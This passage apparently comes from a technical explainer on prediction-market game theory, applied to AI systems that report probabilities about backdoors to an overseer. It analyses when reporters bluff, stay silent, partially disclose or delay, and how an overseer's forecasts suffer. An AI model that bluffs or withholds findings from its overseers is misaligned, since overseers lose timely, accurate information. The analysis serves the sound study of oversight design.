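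To find out how much bluffing an equilibrium can contain, they restrict Alice to two strategies on her first turn, telling the truth or acting as if she had heads. The two are identical when she has heads, so the choice matters only when she has tails. In equilibrium, she tells the truth with probability 2/3 and bluffs with probability 1/3.

Bob takes this into account. Alice has heads half the time and always reports 0.5 then. She has tails the other half and reports 0.5 in a third of those cases. A report of 0.5 therefore comes from heads with probability

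(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

If Bob has heads, he moves the probability to 0.75. If he has tails, he moves it to 0.

Alice is willing to choose at random only if truth and bluffing earn her the same on average. With tails, the truth earns her ln(1/0.75) = 0.288. A bluff first loses her ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.405. Half the time, Bob also has tails and moves the probability to 0, leaving her nothing to correct. The other half, he moves it to 0.75, and she earns ln(1/0.25) = 1.386 by moving it to 0. Her expected total from bluffing is therefore 1.386/2 − 0.405 = 0.288, the same as from the truth. If she bluffed more often, Bob would raise the probability less, and bluffing would earn her less than the truth.

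Alice also expects 0.288 when she has heads. Half comes from her first report and half from raising Bob's 0.75 to 1 when he has heads too.

The amount of bluffing depends on the coins. If heads has probability p, an Alice with tails bluffs with probability

p / ((1 − p) × ((1 − p)^(−1/p) − 1)).

This gives about 6 per cent for p = 0.1 and 76 per cent for p = 0.9. The bluff benefits Alice only when Bob has heads, so she seldom has reason to try it if the coins rarely land heads.

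The restricted game does not allow Alice to stay silent, and Chen and colleagues do not calculate what she would earn if she could. If she leaves the probability at 0.25, Bob moves it to 0.5 if he has heads and to 0 if he has tails. He expects to earn 0.216, as an honest first reporter would. Alice has nothing to add when he has tails, but when he has heads she knows the answer and moves the probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, earning 0.693. Her average is 0.347.

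| Alice's first turn | Alice's average payment | Bob's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, as Bob expects | 0.216 | 0.347 |
| Bluffs on one in three tails, as Bob expects | 0.288 | 0.275 |
| Silent, as Bob expects | 0.347 | 0.216 |

For Alice, bluffing is better than honesty, and silence is better than both. The bluffing equilibrium exists because the rules of the restricted game don't allow silence.

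### Can silence be an equilibrium?

Silence is Alice's best strategy when Bob knows which strategy she is using, but it is an equilibrium only if she also can't gain by deviating when he expects silence. Chen and colleagues left open whether the game with independent signals has any equilibrium. *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2013) settled this for games with a fixed last turn. In the three-turn game, Alice's only equilibrium first report is silence.

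The first half of their argument applies to signals of any kind. Suppose Bob expects one strategy from Alice, but another would give her a higher payoff if he knew she was using it. If she switches to that strategy without telling him, he misreads her reports and does no better than if he had known. Their payoffs have a fixed sum, so she does at least as well as if he had known, which is better than she would have done without switching. An equilibrium strategy must therefore be one that is best for Alice when Bob knows it. With independent signals, silence is the only such strategy.

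For the second half, Gao and colleagues had to specify what Bob does after every report Alice might make, including those he never expects. Their formula is easiest to understand in odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Bob multiplies the odds in Alice's report by the factor by which his own signal would change the starting odds. This combines her report with his signal as if they were two conditionally independent tests. If the result is outside the range of probabilities his signal allows, he stops at the limit.

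In the vote, a yes from his manager raises the odds from 1 to 2.2. If Alice unexpectedly reports 0.6875, which is also odds of 2.2, he moves to odds of 4.84, a probability of 0.829, which is below the 0.875 he would report if he fully trusted her. The table shows what Alice expects when she knows of a yes vote.

| Alice's first report | Bob expects honesty | Bob expects silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6875 (honest) | 0.072 | 0.076 |
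| 0.5 (silent) | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 0.3125 (bluff) | 0.141 | 0.076 |

The first column shows the results if Bob treats an unexpected 0.5 as uninformative. Bluffing is by far her best choice if he expects honesty, but it is worse for her than silence if he expects silence.

The coin game violates one of the conditions that Gao and colleagues impose, because Alice's coin becomes irrelevant once Bob has tails. Their formula nevertheless works there. A Bob with heads responds to a first report r by moving to 3r/(1 + 2r), and Alice's expected total, whichever side her coin shows, is

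½ ln((16/9) × (1 − r) × (1 + 2r)).

This is highest at r = 0.25, the starting probability, where it equals 0.347. At r = 0.5 it is 0.288.

The difference between the two columns helps to reconcile these results with more alarming statements about bluffing. Rahul Sami, one of the researchers behind the 2010 paper, had already studied independent signals with Stanko Dimitrov. In an interview for The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*, he said that "it could happen quite widely that bluffing is profitable". Bluffing is profitable against reporters who take each other's statements at face value. When reporters understand each other's incentives, the overseer should expect an uninformative first report more often than a misleading one. Either way, the overseer gets the answer later. In the coin example, the answer is known after Bob's turn if Alice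 is honest, but it may take until Alice's second turn if she stays silent.

### A lie or an omission?

If Alice sees tails and stays silent, she leaves the probability that both coins are heads at 0.25, even though she knows it is zero. That number is still accurate for anyone who has seen only her report, because she would also have left it there if she had seen heads.

Alice's first report must be accurate in this sense, that is, calibrated, to leave Bob as little as possible. Chen and colleagues call this property consistency, and Gao and colleagues note that it holds in every equilibrium of the three-turn game, however the signals are related.

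The bluffing equilibrium of the restricted coin game fails this test. When Alice reports 0.5, she has heads three quarters of the time, so the true probability is 0.375. Bob gains 0.021 on average just by correcting 0.5 to 0.375. If the rules allowed Alice to report 0.375 in the same situations, her expected score would be 0.309 instead of 0.288.

But consistency is a property of Alice's reports over many games, and a single report can still point the wrong way. If Alice reports 0.375 when her signal is tails, she raises the probability from 0.25 although she knows that the answer is no. This is a bluff as usually defined, because she reports against her own signal. Bob has allowed for such bluffs, so they do not deceive him on average, and Alice's strategy as a whole is vague even though this report, taken alone, is a lie.

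Anunrojwong and colleagues build on this second view by showing that one can describe any equilibrium strategy for Alice's first turn as a rule for disclosing her signal. She draws an announcement at random, with probabilities that depend on her signal, and reports the probability of "yes" given that announcement. She is honest if the announcement always reveals her signal, and silent if the two are unrelated. In other cases, she reveals some of the information in her signal but not all of it.

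Economists call the study of such rules Bayesian persuasion. A sender chooses in advance how her announcements will depend on her information, and a receiver who knows the rule acts on what he infers. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets*, introduced this kind of commitment into the Alice-Bob-Alice game. Alice must announce her rule and stick to it, so she cannot mislead Bob by secretly switching to another. Kong and Schoenebeck consider this assumption reasonable if the game is repeated, because the other traders would eventually learn how to interpret her announcements.

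Anunrojwong and colleagues show that Alice hardly needs the commitment. For any small margin of error, the market without commitment has an approximate equilibrium in which Alice plays almost exactly the best rule she could have committed to, and neither reporter could gain more than that margin by deviating. As in Gao and colleagues' argument, this is because a secret switch to the best rule could only make Bob's errors worse. The result assumes that the expected score of an honest report varies smoothly with the forecaster's belief.

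The receiver in this persuasion problem is a third person, who makes a decision based on the forecast. Every proper scoring rule corresponds to such a decision, and the expected score of an honest forecast equals the best expected payoff of a person acting on it. For example, an overseer who can release, delay or reject an update faces a decision with three options. Bob's expected payment is the amount by which his information raises this person's expected payoff, and Alice chooses her disclosure to make that amount as small as possible.

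### How much to disclose

The best rule is to disclose nothing when signals are independent and everything when they are conditionally independent. For other signals, the best rule can be partial disclosure, even if Alice has only two possible signals. In one of Kong and Schoenebeck's examples, when Alice receives the first signal, she reveals it 82 per cent of the time and otherwise makes the announcement she always makes after the second. Her reports must average out to the prior, so if her signal is informative, the two announcements move the probability in opposite directions. She therefore moves it the wrong way in 18 per cent of the cases where she receives the first signal, although Bob always knows what her announcements mean on average.

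Alice may also have to disclose a little to learn what Bob knows. Suppose each of them sees one of two fair coins, and the question is whether the coins match. If Alice is silent, Bob's probability is 0.5 whichever side his coin shows, so his report tells her nothing and neither earns anything. Kong and Schoenebeck let her announce her true result with a tiny probability and a random one otherwise. Bob then moves his report slightly up or down, which reveals his coin, and Alice collects nearly the whole payment at the end.

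Kong and Schoenebeck approximate Alice's best rule by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Their approach relies on their proof that she never needs more different announcements than she has signals. Anunrojwong and colleagues extend the range of cases that a computer can solve efficiently.

| Paper | What must be small | Condition on the scoring rule | Result |
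|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and Schoenebeck | The number of Alice's signals | The expected score is a sum of separate terms, one per outcome, and meets a smoothness condition | Approximate |
| Anunrojwong and colleagues | The number of Alice's signals | A weaker smoothness condition | Approximate |
| Anunrojwong and colleagues | The number of Bob's signals | The expected score consists of a limited number of linear pieces | Exact |
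| Anunrojwong and colleagues | The numbers of Bob's signals and of outcomes | The weaker smoothness condition | Approximate |

The logarithmic and quadratic rules satisfy the conditions in every row except the third. Rules with linear pieces correspond to decisions with a limited number of options. They are proper but not strictly proper, because two forecasts that lead to the same decision are equally good. "Approximate" means that Alice can get as close to her best payment as she likes, and that the computing time grows only moderately as she demands more accuracy.

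However, the computing time grows very quickly with the quantities that must be small. An AI system that has read a whole codebase could have made any of an enormous number of findings. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest merging similar signals into a few groups and hoping for a good approximation. Anunrojwong and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists for the general case, and expect that even adding a fourth turn, for Bob, could require new techniques.

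### Does anyone misreport outright?

Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) assume that traders hide information but do not misreport it. To defend this assumption, they cite Anunrojwong and colleagues, who they say found no misreporting in equilibrium in a restricted setting, even though the rules allowed it.

Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that a first report in equilibrium can be treated as the true probability given some announcement. This rules out reports that a well-informed listener would have to correct, such as the 0.5 in the restricted coin game, but still allows strategies like the one with the 82 per cent, in which Alice sometimes moves the probability against her own evidence. The proof covers only two reporters and three turns, and it relies on Bob knowing how Alice behaves. If he wrongly expects her to be honest, as in the first column of the table for the vote, she can gain most by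 deceiving him.

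## What decides whether reporters rush or delay?

According to Chen and Waggoner, reporters rush to reveal what they know when their signals are informational substitutes, and delay when their signals are informational complements. Signals are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already knows the others, and complements if each is worth more.

Their introductory example is a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes, because someone who has seen dark clouds learns less from the barometer. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air condenses) are complements, because each alone is a poor guide to rain, but rain is likely when the two are close.

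The results on independent signals are special cases of Chen and Waggoner's theory. Under the LMSR, conditionally independent signals are substitutes and unconditionally independent signals are complements. The theory also covers signals that are independent in neither sense, and scoring rules other than the logarithmic one.

### What a signal is worth

The value of a signal depends on the decision it serves. Suppose a person's payoff u(d, ω) depends on their decision d and the true answer ω. They see signal A, update their belief and choose the best decision. The value of A is their average payoff:

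V(A) = E[ max over d of E[u(d, ω) | A] ].

Reporting a probability under a scoring rule is also a decision, and its payoff is the score. Under the LMSR with b = 1, V(A) is −H(ω | A), where H(ω | A) is the uncertainty about the answer ω that remains after seeing A.

The marginal value of signal B to someone who knows A is V(A, B) − V(A). It is never negative, because a person can ignore information that doesn't help. Bob expects to earn this amount if Alice honestly reports A and he then honestly adds B. In the earlier examples, an 80 per cent accurate backdoor test is worth 0.193 on its own and 0.126 to someone who knows the other test's result. When the question is whether two coins both landed heads, seeing one coin is worth 0.216 on its own and 0.347 to someone who has seen the other.

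Chen and Waggoner show that a signal's marginal value also measures how far it moves beliefs on average. The scoring rule determines how that distance is measured, and for the LMSR the distance is relative entropy. When signals are substitutes, each further signal moves beliefs less on average than it would have on its own.

### Revealing part of a signal

A reporter may reveal only part of what it knows, so the definition has to cover partial information. Let A′ be some part of the information in A. Signals are substitutes if

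V(A′, B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A, B) − V(A),

which means that B loses value, or at least gains none, as more of A becomes known. For complements, the inequality points the other way. A and B can each be one reporter's signal or the combined signals of several. If the inequality is strict in all but the trivial cases, the substitutes or complements are strict.

The weak, moderate and strong versions of the definition differ in which parts of a signal count. Suppose Alice's signal is a number from 1 to 6.

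| Version | What Alice may reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The whole signal or nothing | "4" |
| Moderate | Also a coarser version of the signal | "More than 3" |
| Strong | Also a version that depends partly on chance | "High", with a probability that rises with the number |

Strong substitutes are always moderate substitutes, and moderate substitutes are always weak ones. The same is true of complements.

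Chen and Waggoner use a two-part question to show that weak substitutes need not be moderate ones. Suppose an overseer asks two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Alice and Bob both know the answer to question one. Each also holds half of a key to question two, and each half is useless alone. A correct answer is worth 1.2 points on question one and 1 point on question two.

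Alice's whole signal adds 0.6 points for someone who knows nothing, since they would have guessed question one correctly half the time. It adds only 0.5 for someone who already has Bob's signal, because it then helps only with question two, so the signals are substitutes by the weak definition. But if Alice reveals only the answer to question one, Bob's signal adds nothing for the listener. It would add 0.5 if she had also revealed her half of the key. Alice therefore has a reason to give the answer early and keep her half of the key for later.

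The only way to make a signal with two possible values coarser is to reveal nothing, but revealing it with some probability can still be the best strategy, as the earlier example of partial disclosure showed. The results about markets use the strong version because a reporter's strategy may be any function of its signal, including a random one.

### Rush and delay

Chen and Waggoner's theorems apply to any strictly proper scoring rule and assume that the market starts at the prior. They also require signals to be distinguishable, meaning that if any group of reporters had found something different, the probability of the answer would also differ. Honest reports then reveal the signals behind them.

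In a rush, every reporter reveals everything before the next newcomer's first turn. Chen and Waggoner define a delay by the order of reporters' last turns. Each reporter reveals nothing until the one just before it in that order has had its last turn.

Suppose the order is Alice, Bob, Carol, Alice, Bob, Carol. In a rush, Alice reveals her signal on turn 1 and Bob reveals his on turn 2. Carol can reveal hers on turn 3 or turn 6, because by then nobody else has anything to add. In a delay, Bob waits until turn 5 and Carol until turn 6. Alice can reveal hers on turn 1 or turn 4 and does equally well either way, because the others stay silent until after turn 4.

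If signals are strict strong substitutes, every equilibrium is a rush. If they are strict strong complements, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a delay. Both theorems hold for any reporters and any order of turns, and both have converses. If distinguishable signals are not strong substitutes, there is some order of turns for which no perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a rush. If they are not strong complements, there is some order for which none is a delay.

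Gao and colleagues had already found the delay pattern for unconditionally independent signals under the LMSR. They also considered reporters who choose when to speak, and their results suggest that if three reporters could each choose one of ten time slots, all three would wait and the overseer would learn nothing in the first seven slots.

### Why the theorems hold

Both proofs work backwards from the last turn, which is always honest. For substitutes, suppose a reporter with signal c reveals only part of it now and will reveal the rest on its next turn. Let P stand for everything that is public after its current report, and Q for everything that is public just before its next turn. Its next report will earn V(Q, c) − V(Q). Because other reporters may have spoken in between, Q contains at least as much information as P, and strict substitutes give

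V(Q, c) − V(Q) < V(P, c) − V(P).

The right-hand side is what the reporter would have earned by revealing the rest immediately. The reporter therefore does better by revealing everything now and making no further reports.

When the pieces of information are complements, a reporter who reveals something now, raising the public information from P₀ to P, earns V(P) − V(P₀). If the reporter waits until others have revealed B, the same disclosure earns more, V(P, B) − V(P₀, B). The reporter therefore does better to stay silent and reveal everything later.

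The two arguments depend to different degrees on what other reporters do. A reporter that reports everything it knows and then stops has earned its reward whatever the others do next. One that unexpectedly stays silent gains only if the others still report honestly afterwards. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium guarantees this by excluding empty threats. The theorem about rushing also holds for equilibria that allow such threats, but the theorem about delay does not.

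The Alice-Bob-Alice game is enough to prove both converses. If signals are not strong substitutes, then for some A, B and A′ the signal B is worth less to someone who knows A′ than to someone who knows A. Give A to Alice and B to Bob. Their total expected payment is fixed, so Alice earns more when Bob earns less. If she is honest, he earns V(A, B) − V(A). If she reveals only A′, he earns at most V(A′, B) − V(A′), which is less, so honesty cannot be an equilibrium. The converse for complements uses the same game to show that silence cannot be an equilibrium.

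The same pattern appears outside markets, in a model of question-and-answer forums by Jain and colleagues that Chen and Waggoner discuss. Each participant posts only once but chooses when. In one version, the asker draws a random threshold and rewards the participant whose answer lifts the value of the collected information above it. The chance of winning is proportional to the answer's marginal value, so participants post as early as they can if their information is substitutes and as late as they can if it is complements. An overseer who lets each AI system choose when to give its single answer could see the same behaviour.

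### The argument in terms of mutual information

For the Alice-Bob-Alice game under the LMSR, the short proof by Kong and Schoenebeck described earlier compares what Alice earns by revealing everything first with what she earns by revealing everything last. The difference is called interaction information:

I(c_A; ω) − I(c_A; ω | c_B) = I(c_A; c_B) − I(c_A; c_B | ω).

Interaction information has the same value whichever two of the three variables one compares first. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it can be negative. It is 0.066 for the two backdoor tests, whose results partly repeat each other, and −0.131 for the two coins, which give more information together than separately.

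The same notation shows why splitting the disclosure doesn't help. If Alice reveals a part S first and everything else last, she expects

I(S; ω) + I(c_A; ω | c_B, S).

If the signals are conditionally independent, the second term is at most I(c_A; ω | S). By the chain rule for mutual information, the total is then at most I(c_A; ω), which she would earn by revealing everything first.

When the signals are unconditionally independent, the first term is at most I(S; ω | c_B) and the total is at most I(c_A; ω | c_B), the amount she would earn by revealing everything last. Kong and Schoenebeck note that the same reasoning works for any number of reporters and any order of turns.

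### Measuring how signals combine

Chen and colleagues summarise the relation between two reporters' signals in a single number, the complementarity coefficient:

C = (Alice's expected payment if only she reports + Bob's if only he reports) / their total when both report honestly.

Values above 1 indicate substitutes, and values below 1 complements. The coefficient cannot exceed 2, because neither reporter alone can earn more than both together. Under the LMSR with b = 1, the earlier examples and two limiting cases give:

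| Signals | Alice alone | Bob alone | Both | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one 80% test result | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 2 |
| Two 80% tests, errors correlated at 0.25 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.271 | 1.42 |
| Two 80% tests, independent errors | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.319 | 1.21 |
| Two of five managers' votes | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.158 | 0.91 |
| Two coins, "are both heads?" | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.562 | 0.77 |
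| Two coins, "do they match?" | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

The distance of C from 1 is the interaction information divided by the total. For the independent tests this is 0.066/0.319, or 0.21.

Chen and colleagues prove that C is above 1 when signals are informative, distinct and conditionally independent. It is below 1 for unconditionally independent signals if the market starts at the prior and no combination of the other reporters' findings makes a signal irrelevant. But C compares only whole signals, so outside these two classes a value above 1 doesn't rule out a gain from partial disclosure. C can also change during the game, as reports change what everyone believes about the signals. They call its lowest value over the rest of the game the complementarity bound, and use it to estimate how fast a modified market approaches the right answer.

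### Signals between the extremes

Many signals are neither conditionally nor unconditionally independent. Gao and colleagues studied such signals under the LMSR in the three-turn game, with only two possible signals for Alice. They showed that if an equilibrium exists, Alice must begin by telling the truth, staying silent, or mixing the two in a particular way. In the mixed strategy, she always makes the same vague report after one signal. After the other, she makes that report some of the time and tells the truth the rest of the time. The earlier example in which Alice reveals one signal 82 per cent of the time has this form.

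The mixture is an equilibrium only if the vague report and the truth give the reporter the same payoff after the signal that leads her to randomise. Strategies that are vague after both signals are also an exception, but such an equilibrium can exist only in games that also have a truthful one.

Gao and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that an equilibrium always exists and that Alice uses one of these strategies in it. Anunrojwong and colleagues later came close to proving existence with the approximate equilibria described earlier, which require no form of independence.

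Gao and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for truth-telling that does not require conditional independence. A truthful equilibrium exists if Alice's expected payment, assuming Bob interprets every report correctly, falls steadily as her report moves from her honest probability towards the one she would report if she had the other signal.

In their example, the prior probability of "yes" is 0.45. Alice's signal moves it to 0.71 or 0.31, and Bob's moves it to 0.58 or 0.25. If the answer is yes, Bob gets his more favourable signal with probability 0.80 when Alice gets hers and 0.75 when she does not, so the signals are slightly related even given the answer. Alice alone would earn 0.078, Bob alone 0.056 and both together 0.120, which gives a coefficient of 1.11.

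### Does the answer cause the evidence?

Knowing where signals come from helps in guessing whether they are substitutes. *The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012), which builds on earlier work by Hong and Page, distinguishes generated signals from interpreted ones. A generated signal is an effect of the answer, such as an imprecise measurement of it. An interpreted signal is a partial view of the facts that determine the answer. For example, someone estimating a car's value may look at its age and mileage but not its condition.

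Wellman and colleagues represent the difference with causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects. If the answer is the only common cause of two signals, knowing it removes the link between them, so they are conditionally independent. If the two signals show separate causes of the answer, knowing the answer creates a link between them, as with the managers' votes.

Wellman and colleagues apply this distinction to the market results of Chen and colleagues. The broken products are generated signals, which in this case are substitutes. The votes resemble interpreted signals, and they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Real cases can mix the two kinds. If two reporters look at some of the same facts, their interpreted signals overlap and are usually neither conditionally nor unconditionally independent. Hong and Page showed that interpreted signals with two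 possible values can be conditionally independent only in a very contrived case, where each reporter misses exactly one relevant fact and no two miss the same one.

The two kinds of signal also produce different patterns of error. According to Hong and Page, if two reporters make independent and informative predictions, and each predicts either outcome equally often, then each is less likely to be right when the other is right. In the example of the managers' votes, a forecaster who knows one vote and predicts the same result for the whole group is right 68.75 per cent of the time. Two such forecasters who each know a different manager's vote are both right 43.75 per cent of the time, compared with 47.3 per cent if one being right did not affect the other's chances.

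### Which kind of signal would AI reporters have?

None of these works tests the theory on AI reporters, so applying it to them is an inference. Models that examine the same evidence should resemble reporters with substitutes. If an overseer gives several models the same code and asks whether it contains a backdoor, a second opinion will often repeat the first. Gorbett and colleagues measured a positive error correlation of about 0.25 between language models, which is consistent with this. In the table above, a correlation of this size raises the coefficient from 1.21 to 1.42.

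Models that receive separate pieces of a case should resemble reporters whose information is complementary (complements). For example, one model might check whether an update can read passwords and another whether it can send data out, when the update is dangerous only if it can do both. Gao and colleagues compare such cases to a jigsaw puzzle in which each reporter holds one piece and the question is about the whole picture. A reporter that will speak again would then have reason to wait.

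The inference could fail in either direction. Separate pieces of evidence may be substitutes rather than complements. The three reporters in the opening example see different things, but a backdoor could leave traces in the code, the code's behaviour and the developers' messages. Their findings would then all be effects of the same backdoor, so they would probably be substitutes.

Models that examine the same evidence could also have complementary signals, for instance if each notices a different feature of the code or if they rarely make the same mistake. Suppose two tests are each 80 per cent accurate and never fail on the same update (an error correlation of −0.25), so they are right whenever they agree. Together they are worth 0.416, and the coefficient falls to 0.93. Alice would now earn 0.193 by revealing everything first and 0.223 by revealing everything last. An overseer who selects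 models that make different mistakes would therefore get a better final forecast, but could also give the reporters a reason to delay.

### No substitutes for every purpose

The inference about AI reporters assumes the LMSR, and another scoring rule or decision can reverse it. Chen and Waggoner attribute substitutability to how far each additional signal moves beliefs and to the curvature of the expected payoff as a function of belief. Curvature matters because information is worth most where that function bends sharply. In the earlier example with the quadratic rule and a prior of 0.9, conditionally independent tests were not substitutes.

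Unconditionally independent signals can likewise fail to be complements. Suppose either of two components is enough to create a backdoor, and each is independently present with probability one half, so the prior probability of a backdoor is 0.75. An overseer gains 0.25 by blocking an update that has a backdoor, loses 0.75 by blocking one that doesn't, and gets nothing by letting an update through. Before any inspection, blocking has an expected payoff of zero. Inspecting one component is worth 0.125, because half the time it reveals a backdoor. Inspecting both is worth 0.1875, so the second inspection adds only half as much as the first. This is one of Chen and Waggoner's examples, put in terms of backdoors. Under the LMSR, the same two inspections would be complements.

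Some signals are complements no matter what decision they inform. Chen and Waggoner prove this, in the moderate sense, for two independent coins when the event to predict is whether they match and each coin's probability of heads is between 0.25 and 0.75. No scoring rule can turn such signals into strict substitutes, which limits what an overseer can achieve by redesigning the payment.

Substitutes have no comparable guarantee. For example, the two 80 per cent tests with independent errors are strong substitutes under the LMSR, but they are complements for an overseer who will block an update only if the probability of a backdoor exceeds 0.9. A single test moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, so it never changes the decision and is worth nothing by itself. Two positive results move the probability to 0.94, which leads the overseer to block the update.

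Chen and Waggoner use the same construction for their general proof. They choose a payoff that is flat over all the beliefs a single signal can produce, and all averages of those beliefs, and rises beyond them. The construction fails for the weak version if the signals sometimes all carry the same decisive evidence, because a single signal can then produce the most extreme beliefs. In the moderate version, a reporter may reveal only whether this has happened, so the proof can start again with the remaining cases. Signals are therefore moderate or strong substitutes for every decision only if each signal alone reveals as much about the answer as all of them together.

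## Does all the information come out in the end?

When reporters wait or bluff, the overseer may receive their information late or never. If every reporter has a known last turn, the main problem is delay. Each reporter's last report is honest, so the forecast after the final turn normally reflects all the signals, whatever the reporters did earlier. If a reporter can always come back for another turn, it never has to reveal its information, which could in principle stay hidden for good.

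### How much is still missing?

Chen and colleagues measure the missing information by comparing the standing probability with the full-information probability, the one that a person who knew every reporter's signal would give. They define the information deficit after i reports as

D_i = E[ D(p* || p_i) ],

where p* is the full-information probability, p_i is the standing probability and D is relative entropy. The average E runs over all signals the reporters might have received and over any randomness in their strategies. The deficit is zero only if the forecast is certain to match the full-information probability.

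Under the LMSR with b = 1, the expected payment for report i, given the signals, is

Σ p* log(p_i / p_(i−1)) = Σ p* log(p* / p_(i−1)) − Σ p* log(p* / p_i),

with the sums running over the possible answers. On average, this equals D_(i−1) − D_i. Each reporter therefore expects to earn exactly the amount by which its report lowers the deficit, and the deficit is the money that later reports can still earn.

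The table applies this to the question of whether two coins both landed heads, for Alice's three strategies from an earlier table.

| Alice's first turn | Deficit at the start | After Alice | After Bob | After Alice's last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.562 | 0.347 | 0 | 0 |
| Bluffs on one in three tails | 0.562 | 0.462 | 0.187 | 0 |
| Silent | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.347 | 0 |

Every row ends at zero, so no information is lost by the end, but the amount an overseer sees in the forecast after Bob's turn varies widely from row to row.

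A bluff against a trusting reporter can make the forecast worse than it was at the start. In the example of the managers' votes, the deficit begins at 0.158. If Alice always reports the opposite of what she knows and Bob believes her, the deficit rises to 0.382 and is still 0.365 after Bob's turn, until Alice's final correction removes it.

### When honest last reports hide something

An honest report is a single number, and a reporter can arrive at the same number from different signals. This is harmless if the difference between the signals no longer matters. For example, once Alice has revealed that her coin landed tails, Bob reports a zero probability of two heads whichever side his own coin shows, and the overseer doesn't need to know which side it was.

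Suppose instead that the question is whether exactly one of the two fair coins landed heads. This is the earlier question of whether the coins match, with "yes" and "no" swapped, so each reporter's probability is 0.5 whichever side their coin shows. Both honestly report 0.5 on every turn, including their last, although their two coins together determine the answer. The deficit stays at 0.693.

Encryption can produce the same situation. If one reporter finds a scrambled yes-or-no message and another finds the random key that unscrambles it, neither alone has any evidence of whether the message is yes or no.

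Chen and Waggoner exclude such cases by requiring that signals be distinguishable. Kong and Schoenebeck handle them by assuming that a reporter announces the signal it reveals as well as its probability. But the payment gives Bob no reason to announce his signal. If he told Alice which side his coin showed, she would collect the whole 0.693.

The problem also depends on the coins being exactly fair. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.6, Alice reports 0.4 when she has heads and 0.6 when she has tails, so an honest report reveals her coin.

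### What changes when there is no last turn?

Chen and colleagues' argument about bluffing also applies to games without a last turn. If signals are unconditionally independent and each one matters whatever the others turn out to be, no equilibrium is certain to reveal everything after a finite number of reports. If there were such an equilibrium, whoever made the second-to-last informative report could report again after the last one, and so would gain by bluffing, as in the Alice-Bob-Alice game.

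This result leaves open whether the forecast gets ever closer to the right answer. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) proves that it does for a broad class of questions. In the paper's model, the world is in one of finitely many states. Each reporter knows only that the state belongs to some set, and the reporters' combined knowledge identifies the state. They take turns in a fixed order, infinitely many times within a finite period, so the turns come faster and faster.

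If the question is separable (defined below), the reports converge to the truth in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no reporter can gain by changing only its own. For any margin of error, the probability that a report misses the truth by more than that margin approaches zero as the turns continue. The theorem holds for every strictly proper scoring rule and every starting forecast, and it doesn't require the signals to be independent in any sense.

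The proof follows the beliefs of an outsider who knows the reporters' strategies and sees only their reports. These beliefs never drift in a predictable direction, so by a standard theorem of probability they settle down. Suppose they settled while states with different answers were still possible. By separability, some reporter would then disagree with the outsider and could earn at least a fixed amount by correcting the forecast on any late turn. But the total payment is limited, so what a reporter can still expect to earn by following its equilibrium strategy shrinks towards zero. The reporter would eventually do better to make the correction, which contradicts equilibrium.

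Bluffing therefore cannot keep the forecast wrong forever. But the theorem applies only if an equilibrium exists, and Ostrovsky leaves open whether one does for the standard market scoring rule with infinitely many turns. The assumptions about reporters also matter. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that, even for separable questions, the information may not all come out if some traders have imprecise beliefs and are ambiguity-averse, meaning they dislike bets with unknown odds. How much comes out then depends partly on the starting price, which an uninformed market maker sets.

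### Which questions are separable?

A question is non-separable if the reporters could all agree on an answer, whatever their signals, while that answer might still be wrong. Let X(ω) be the correct answer in state ω, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, and let Π_i(ω) be the set of states that reporter i considers possible in that state. The question is non-separable if there are a probability distribution P over the states and a number v such that

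E_P[X | Π_i(ω)] = v for every reporter i and every state ω with P(ω) > 0,

and X(ω) differs from v in at least one of those states. Otherwise it is separable. P need not be the prior, because earlier reports may have led the reporters to P.

The question of whether the number of heads is odd fails the condition when P gives each of the four results a probability of 1/4 and v = 0.5. Ostrovsky shows that everyone reporting 0.5 forever is then an equilibrium. Alice could try the tiny disclosure described earlier, reporting 0.51 to get Bob to reveal his coin. But if Bob believes that her report carries no information, he moves the probability back to 0.5 whichever side his coin shows, and she learns nothing.

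Ostrovsky also gives a test for separability, which he credits to the economists Peter DeMarzo and Costis Skiadas. For every possible consensus v, there must be a way to assign points to each reporter's signals so that the total is positive whenever the correct answer is above v and negative whenever it is below.

The question about two heads passes the test. For any v between 0 and 1, each head can score 1 point and each tail −2. Two heads then total 2, one head and one tail total −1, and two tails total −4, so only the "yes" state has a positive total.

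If the question is whether the number of heads is odd, the totals for heads-tails and tails-heads would both have to be positive, and those for heads-heads and tails-tails both negative. But each pair of results contains the same four signals, so the two totals in each pair add up to the same number, which cannot be both positive and negative.

The test implies that a question is separable whenever its answer rises steadily with a sum of numbers, one from each reporter. Majority votes are an example. Conditionally independent tests are another, if the answer is the probability given all the results, because each result multiplies the odds by a factor and so adds a term to the logarithm of the odds. Questions about the lowest, highest or median of the reporters' numbers are also separable.

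These findings show that complementarity and separability are different properties, though easily confused. The signals about two heads are complements, which gives reporters a reason to wait. But the question is separable, so the answer still comes out eventually.

Ostrovsky notes that even for non-separable questions, all the information comes out for almost every prior in any equilibrium where reporters don't act at random. It is an open question whether some information can stay hidden when reporters do act at random.

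### Can the overseer ask better questions?

An overseer who does not know what each reporter has seen cannot check whether a question is separable. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) shows that very few questions are separable under every possible division of the information. A yes-or-no question is one of them only if its answer in one state differs from its answer in all the others. The only other type has three possible values, with the highest in one state, the lowest in another and the middle value in all the rest.

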